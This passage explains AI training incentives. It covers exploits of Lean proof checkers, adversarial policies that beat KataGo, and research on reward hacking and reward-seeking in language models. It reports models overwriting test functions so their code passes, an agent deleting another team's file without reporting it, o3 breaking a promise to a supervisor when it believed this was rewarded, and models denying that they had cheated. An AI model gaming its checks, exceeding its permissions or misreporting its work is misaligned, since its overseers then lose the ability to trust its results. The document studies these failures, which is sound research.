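Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones and recommends checking them with Comparator. Comparator starts from a trusted copy of the statement, builds the submitted proof in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly that statement, and runs it through the kernel again. Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator and allowed only Lean's three standard axioms. This excludes unfinished proofs, added assumptions, and calculations that bypass the kernel by relying on compiled code. AlphaProof's final check also restricted axioms in this way.

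These measures block many unlisted actions, but they still rely on the kernel. According to the July release notes from Lean (2026), the bug behind the false Collatz disproof could also get past Comparator. Independent kernels help because a false proof must then exploit a flaw in each of them. They help less when they share code or design, just as language models with similar training share mistakes. The checker lean4lean, for example, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. A prover can also search for flaws in several kernels at once, so users need up-to-date versions of all of them.

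Better software cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. For a result whose statement is not already in Mathlib, the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* requires a Lean expert to confirm that the statement matches the claim. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* prove simple facts about each new definition, since a definition that fails an easy test is probably wrong. They also run provers on new statements, because a surprisingly easy proof or disproof often reveals a mistake, provided that someone inspects it before counting it as a result.

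Fixing the statement before anyone has a proof also helps. For Erdős problem 367, Boris Alexeev had Aristotle formalize the proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, with only minor technical changes, so the prover could not choose an easier version of the problem.

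## Go programs trained only to win

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins, after a fixed bonus for White. A computer can determine the winner from these rules, so a developer who gives a program 1 for a win and 0 for a loss is rewarding the goal itself. With a proof checker, someone first has to translate the goal into a formal statement, and the checker can accept a theorem that nobody meant to state.

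Programs trained on this reward became far stronger than any human player. Researchers then trained an opponent that beat one of the best programs almost every time, although the opponent loses to amateurs.

### Why a perfect player could not be exploited

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. If a program plays its equilibrium strategy, no opponent, however strong or unusual, can do better against it than by playing the other strategy in the pair. This guarantee is stronger than the one for language models scored against one another's answers, where honesty was best only if the other models were honest. Two players with opposite rewards also have nothing to gain from colluding.

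In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with equal probability scores 50% on average against every opponent, if a tie counts as half a win. A player who always picks rock also scores 50% against a copy of itself, but loses every game to an opponent who always picks paper. A strategy's exploitability is how far its best opponent can score above the equilibrium result. It is zero for the random player and 50 percentage points for the one who always picks rock.

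Go has no hidden information or chance, and the usual bonus points for White rule out draws, so either Black or White has a strategy that always wins. A perfect program would win every game with that colour, and so at least half its games if the players alternated colours. The reward is incentive compatible in the sense that the best possible policy is the unbeatable one the designer wants. However, Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can calculate that policy.

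### Learning from games against itself

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program. Like AlphaProof, it combines a tree search with a neural network. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and more visits make it stronger.

KataGo learns by playing games against itself. Training adjusts its network to suggest the moves the search preferred and to predict who won. The improved network then guides the search in new games. The network also learns to predict details such as who will own each point on the board, but only to speed up training.

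The score in self-play doesn't measure exploitability, because two equal copies each win half their games on average. Self-play may also never converge. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock would switch to paper to beat its copy, then to scissors, then back to rock. If it instead responded to the average of all its past play, its average play would approach choosing each move a third of the time.

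*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) notes that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. Other researchers had argued that in real games such as Go, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer as players get stronger. Both points gave reason to hope that a program far above human level would be hard to exploit.

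### Training an opponent for one program

Wang and colleagues tested this by training an adversary network against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves in those games. It could run KataGo's network but not inspect its weights, and its tree search used that network to predict KataGo's replies. To give the adversary a chance of winning at first, the researchers trained it against an early version of KataGo, then against stronger versions with more search.

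A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first successful adversary exploited this. KataGo passed while a few of the adversary's hopeless stones still stood in KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones. Under the computer rules KataGo used in training, the stones stayed and prevented the territory from counting, so the adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Many Go players would say KataGo had really won those games, so even in Go the reward is beyond dispute only if everyone accepts the same rules. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

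They repeated the training against the corrected program and got a different attack, which did not depend on passing. It worked against the original KataGo too:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move and was trained with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. More search helps, but it is not a practical defence, because at 10 million visits KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

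If the players alternate colours, a 97% win rate means KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. Such experiments can give only a lower limit, because a better attacker might exist. For the same reason, a failed attack would not show that a program is safe.

### A ring of stones

A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that KataGo has many opportunities to save its stones. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

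Wu's explanation starts from the network's convolutional design, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points. Such a network could count the empty points around a group by adding up totals from stone to stone. This works for a line of stones or a branching shape, but in a ring the network can keep adding past the starting stone and count the same points again. Large rings whose survival is in doubt are very rare in ordinary games, so training would rarely have rewarded a more complicated method. In many of the positions Wu examined, breaking the ring made the misjudgement disappear.

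People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it a head start of nine stones. With that head start, a human professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent. Other players reproduced the attack against several more leading programs. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

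Wang and colleagues' adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. The adversary is therefore not simply a better Go player than KataGo.

### Average strength and the worst case

Self-play trains the network on positions from games between copies of the program. If both copies misjudge large rings, neither is likely to build or attack one, so the mistake rarely loses a game and training rarely corrects it. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have removed the weaknesses that are easy to find, which leaves those that games between copies are unlikely to expose.

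Suppose a large ring decides one in 1,000 games against ordinary opponents, and the program loses all of those games because of its mistake. This lowers its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Distinguishing such a small drop from chance at two standard errors would take about a million games. But against an opponent that can create a ring in every game, the program can lose nearly every game because of the same mistake. Average strength depends on how often each kind of position comes up, which an opponent can change.

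KataGo's losses differ from the Goodhart effects in earlier cases. When the cleaning robot threw a sheet over the mess, its learned reward gave a dirty kitchen the maximum score. KataGo's reward matched its goal and correctly scored lost games 0. A larger penalty for losing would not have helped, because self-play contained so few losses of this kind. The case violates the assumption that the agent maximizes its reward exactly.

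Something like adversarial Goodhart does happen inside the program. KataGo chooses moves using its own estimate of its chance of winning, and the adversary steers the game towards positions where that estimate is much too high. Manheim and Garrabrant's model has the same structure, with the estimate as the proxy. But the estimate is part of what KataGo learned, so correcting it requires different training games or a better learner, and the reward its developer chose can stay the same.

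### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began adding games that started from positions where the ring attack was under way. These made up about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. It lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that used only 32 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then continued training the adversary against a defended network. The extra training used 8% as much computing as the defence and raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%. The adversary still won by capturing rings, with a slightly different strategy. In *Beyond the Board*, Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) report that an attacker trained against the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Wu added positions from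 the new attacks, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

One attack on the December 2023 network worked without rings, by inducing KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo's line of play depended on capturing a stone in return, but this would have recreated an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The attacker could then rescue a group that had seemed lost. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search.

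Tseng and colleagues also tried alternating attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. Each new KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it generally beat the earlier ones too. But after the ninth round, the newly trained adversary won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. The adversary's training used 26% as much computing as the defender's.

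The remaining experiment tested whether convolutional networks caused the weakness. The researchers used self-play to train a program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points on the board directly. It reached about the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of games to an adversary that had trained against it. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Convolution therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that chooses moves in the same way may discourage exploration, but they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

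The ring attacks differ in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and find every version about equally easy to stop. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general principle.

### How much a costlier attack is worth

The defences did make attacks require more compute. One attacker that trained from an early stage against the final nine-round defender won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at higher visit counts. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. The program would then be safe from attackers with limited compute, though still far from an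 equilibrium.

The difficulty of finding an attack protects a program less when attackers can share what they find. Developing an attack may take thousands of hours of computing, but a person can then copy it with almost no further computing. A human expert reproduced several of the attacks on the defended programs by hand. The defender also has to remove every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. In these experiments, finding a new weakness usually took a fraction of the computing used to train the defender.

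The best evidence for the defence is that a program can learn to resist any fixed attack with little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate many different attacks, and training against all of them. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while attackers probe it. This could work well for a program that its developer can update after a few losses, but it would help less where the first loss does serious harm.

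### Results since then

In the 2025 conference paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 of the original adversary's games, this lowered their measure of the attack's success from 70% to 24%, so the network's design evidently affects the weakness. But they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and both networks in the comparison had learned from human games instead of self-play.

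KataGo adopted transformers in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, describes the new networks as significantly stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of them against a newly trained attacker. The earlier defended networks also looked safe until researchers trained new attackers against them, so better ordinary play does not show that the transformer networks can resist such attacks.

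A Go program can be very strong in ordinary play and still be highly exploitable. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to the Hong Kong news report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026). Shin had a head start of two stones, and KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. Pelrine had beaten an earlier version while giving it a head start of nine stones.

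*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar weakness in programs that learned the fighting game Street Fighter by playing against each other. A newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against the programs from every method tested, so none of the programs was close to an equilibrium.

Other training methods may come closer. Wang and colleagues point to methods that train against a population of opponents or approximate an equilibrium. Equilibrium methods have produced programs that beat professional poker players, and they can handle Stratego, a board game with far more possible games than Go. *GARIP* (2026) tested a simpler change in Connect Four, Othello, Hex and a small version of Japanese chess. It kept the learner close to a running average of its past versions, then trained a new opponent to measure how exploitable the learner was. The change helped only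 in games where ordinary self-play went in cycles.

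## Coding models trained only on correct outcomes

KataGo kept its blind spots because self-play rarely exposed them. A language model can also learn a bad habit from its training examples, even when every answer in them is correct.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) used programming problems that each included one faulty test. For example, one problem asked for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. An honest solution returns 0 and fails that test, while a hack passes it by adding a special case that returns 20.

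### Removing every hack from the training data

The researchers first asked GPT-4o-mini for solutions. In the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request, they told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and that it would get no reward otherwise. Another language model, acting as judge, classified 28% of the solutions as hacks. The researchers drew ten solutions per problem and kept only honest ones. They also read many of these and found two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples without the prompt that had encouraged hacking, a change they call re-contextualization.

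The model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind, although every training example ended in an honest answer. When the researchers trained on the same examples with the prompt left in place, the hack rate fell.

Re-contextualized training on honest answers produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. One reader objected to that comparison because ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for hacks, so the model may have learned to hack only on request.

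The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. Every model hacked more after re-contextualized training than after ordinary training. These results make it less likely that GPT-4o-mini passed on a tendency to hack through answers that showed no sign of it. Models can sometimes pass on traits this way, but usually only to models that share their base model.

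### Why honest answers can teach hacking

The training examples included both the model's reasoning and its final answer. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In the problem about the smallest number, the model wrote that the test was faulty, discussed adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote the correct function. The filter kept this example because the answer was honest. Training therefore taught the model to think about workarounds even when nobody had asked for them.

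A simple calculation shows how this can raise or lower the hack rate. Suppose a model hacks only after considering it. In the training examples it considers hacking half the time and never goes ahead. Suppose also that training moves the model's own rate of considering hacks halfway towards 50%, and halves the chance that it goes ahead:

| Model | Considers a hack | Then goes ahead | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
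| Rarely considers hacking, before training | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Rarely considers hacking, after training | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Often considers hacking, before training | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Often considers hacking, after training | 65% | 30% | 19.5% |

Under these assumptions, hacking rises only if the model originally considered it on fewer than one problem in six. This could be why the same examples made GPT-4o worse and GPT-4.1 better.

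The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not run an important control, which is to train on the answers alone. If the reasoning is responsible, that training should barely increase hacking. They did find the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the right label is obvious, so hacks that slipped past the judge are unlikely to be the cause. It is also unclear whether the effect would last, since with much longer training the honest endings might outweigh the suspicious reasoning.

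The method was supervised training, in which the model imitates a fixed text word by word. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it wrote under the same prompt, so this mismatch between prompts doesn't arise. Azarbal and colleagues say that re-contextualization is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They worry more broadly that any training that makes a model reason more about hacking could have a similar effect, however well the reward detects hacks.

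### Changing the prompt in the other direction

Inoculation prompting is based on the idea that if removing a prompt that encourages hacking can spread the habit, adding one during training might contain it. The developer adds an instruction that permits or invites the unwanted behaviour during training, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction, and removes it after training.

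*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this on arithmetic puzzles in which a model could tamper with the program that checked its answer. When the researchers added a sentence about passing the test, two Qwen models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time in training. The hacking almost disappeared once the researchers removed the sentence. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related method, labelling training examples by how they were evaluated so that the model can learn how behaviour under weak feedback relates to the behaviour a stronger evaluation would reward. Only two small experiments support this method so far.

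### Reinforcement learning with and without a loophole

Researchers tested correct rewards more directly by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. In one version of the environment, the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests so that any program would pass. The prompt named this function but didn't mention the loophole. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After about 80 to 100 training steps, it was hacking in every run.

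| Training | Hack rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | about 0% |
| No loophole | about 0% |
| Loophole | 79% |
| Loophole, with a penalty for every hack | about 0% |
| Loophole, with every hack discarded | 0.9% |

Closing the loophole prevented hacking by making a correct solution the only way to earn the full reward. Detecting and penalizing every hack worked equally well.

Discarding the hacks was slightly less effective, and in some runs hacking slowly increased. Some answers solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the test function. The filter didn't count these as hacks, so training still rewarded them, and overwriting became more common. As in the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, removing bad outcomes did not remove a behaviour that leads to them.

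How well a penalty works also depends on which mistakes the detector makes. When the researchers made a perfect detector wrong at random 10% of the time, the model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the average hack rate was 15%. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only 80% of the time but prevented hacking completely, possibly because it detected the early signs of a hack. Inoculation prompting gave only modest protection, and its results varied widely between runs.

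A loophole doesn't always lead to hacking, because a model has to try an exploit before the reward can reinforce it. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning initially failed to produce hacking in two larger Qwen models.

### A coin at the end of the level

A correct reward can also train the wrong behaviour if that behaviour always earns as much as the right one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the end and often ignored the coin.

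This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent's skills carry over to the new situation, but it uses them for something other than what the designer intended. The reward was correct in every training level, but an agent that sought the coin and one that ran to the right earned the same rewards. Goal misgeneralization resembles causal Goodhart, except that the agent learned the proxy in training and the designer never rewarded that proxy.

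The usual remedy is to add situations in which the two behaviours earn different rewards. The designer has to anticipate the confusion and then include enough levels with the coin elsewhere, because rare cases barely affect the average reward, as with the rings in Go.

### Traits that spread with reward

A trait can become more common in training even if the grader gives no reward for it. Suppose 30% of a model's answers include a remark about what the grader will check, and 60% of these answers earn a reward, compared with 40% of the others. Out of 100 answers, 18 with the remark and 28 without it earn a reward. If the next version of the model imitated only the rewarded answers, about 39% of its answers (18 out of 46) would include the remark.

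This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. When the model copies answers in proportion to their reward,

change in the trait's frequency = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward.

Here, dividing the covariance of 0.042 by the average reward of 0.46 gives an increase of about 9 percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the idea on a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. Traits that correlated positively with the reward became more common, although the reward ignored them, and traits that correlated negatively became rarer.

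Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards.

Suppose a model trains for 10,000 episodes. If they all use one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced up to 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each such trick can be reinforced at most ten times, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced 10,000 times. *Physics of RL* finds the same pattern in a toy model, where enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is rare at first.

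Varied training therefore has a drawback. Although moving the coin around teaches an agent not to rely on the end of the level, training a capable language model on many different tasks may teach it to rely on its grader.

### Reward as an aim and reward as a cause

A model that pursues reward is called reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking with four examples:

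| | Reasons about what earns reward | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacks** | Hardcodes the tests' expected results after concluding that this will earn more | A simulated boat that goes in circles to collect points |
| **Behaves as intended** | Avoids hardcoding because a grader would probably notice | Solves the problem without thinking about reward |

Turner, one of the researchers in the perfect-label experiment, has argued since 2022 that a trained model does not necessarily pursue reward. On this view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and the resulting model may have no concept of reward. Similarly, evolution selected people's genes for reproduction, but most people don't try to have as many children as possible. Turner counts the perfect-label result in favour of this view, because the view had suggested that the reasoning behind an answer would matter as well as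 the answer.

Other readers thought this claimed too much, because researchers had warned before 2022 that models might earn high reward for the wrong reasons. One reader also distinguished the claim that training on a line of reasoning makes that reasoning more common, which the experiment supports, from the claim that training strengthens the computation that originally produced the reasoning. The second claim is less certain, because training favours whatever change most easily makes the same text more likely, and that change could strengthen a different computation.

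Turner's argument seems right as a warning against assuming that every trained model pursues reward. It doesn't rule out that some models learn to do so, and researchers have to measure whether they do.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developer's intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and similar documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewards double ones while users prefer single. If both copies use the quotation marks that the grader supposedly rewards, this is evidence of reward-seeking.

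The documents had to describe both preferences because, in early tests, models that learned only one party's preference often attributed it to the others as well. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

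They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. This trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed much less. If later versions were only better at absorbing the documents, those choices should have shifted too.

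In another test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only by breaking that promise. The invented documents said either that the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted tasks completed.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise if the grader rewards honesty |
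|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. Testing only under the first belief would have made the extra training look like an improvement.

Models that other researchers had trained to hack were also more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. On one coding test, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Hacking and reward-seeking therefore seem related, although a model can learn a single hack without learning to seek reward in general.

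The finding may not apply to every training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Both results could be right, since the models and their training differ.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a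 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

The results below come from Gray Swan, Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
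| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough to suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But the rates are averages over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would also score 0.8%.

Cybersecurity tests in July 2026 found much more cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. On average they passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, so the honest success rate was 26.1%. Forbidding cheating and threatening automatic failure lowered the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four models cheat more. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks,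 and that most denied it when asked.

Cheating rates can't show whether a model's training rewarded cheating or the model learned the habit in some other way. A low rate is also ambiguous, because a reward-seeking model may behave well when it recognizes that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found models that identified tests as tests in their written reasoning and chose the answer a grader would probably want.

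### What a correct reward offers each kind of model

Mechanism design assumes an agent that seeks payment, and a reward-seeking model fits this assumption well. An incentive-compatible reward gives such a model a reason to behave as intended, but only while it expects the reward to apply. Suppose an honest solution succeeds 70% of the time, while a hack succeeds unless the grader detects it. If the grader detects every hack in training, honesty earns more reward there. After deployment, the model will hack whenever it estimates the chance of detection to be below 30%. If it expects no grading at all, the reward gives it no reason to be honest.

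A reward-seeking model trained only on correct outcomes shows adversarial Goodhart once it detects a gap between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants. More training on the correct reward may not help, because a reward-seeking model that predicts the grader accurately already gets the maximum reward. The developer would have to keep the grading reliable wherever the model works, and make sure the model's predictions reflect that.

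A model that has only learned what was rewarded doesn't respond to incentives in this way. Offering the CoinRun agent a larger reward for the coin wouldn't change its behavior without more training. For such a model, a correct reward selects habits during training. It gives hacks no advantage, which was enough for Qwen3-4B in the environment without a loophole. Good habits can also persist when nobody is grading, which is an advantage over reward-seeking.

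However, the filter works only on differences that affect the reward. It can't distinguish seeking the coin from running right if both always earn the same reward, and it can't remove suspicious reasoning that ends in an honest answer. A developer could reward the reasoning too, but a model might then learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them.
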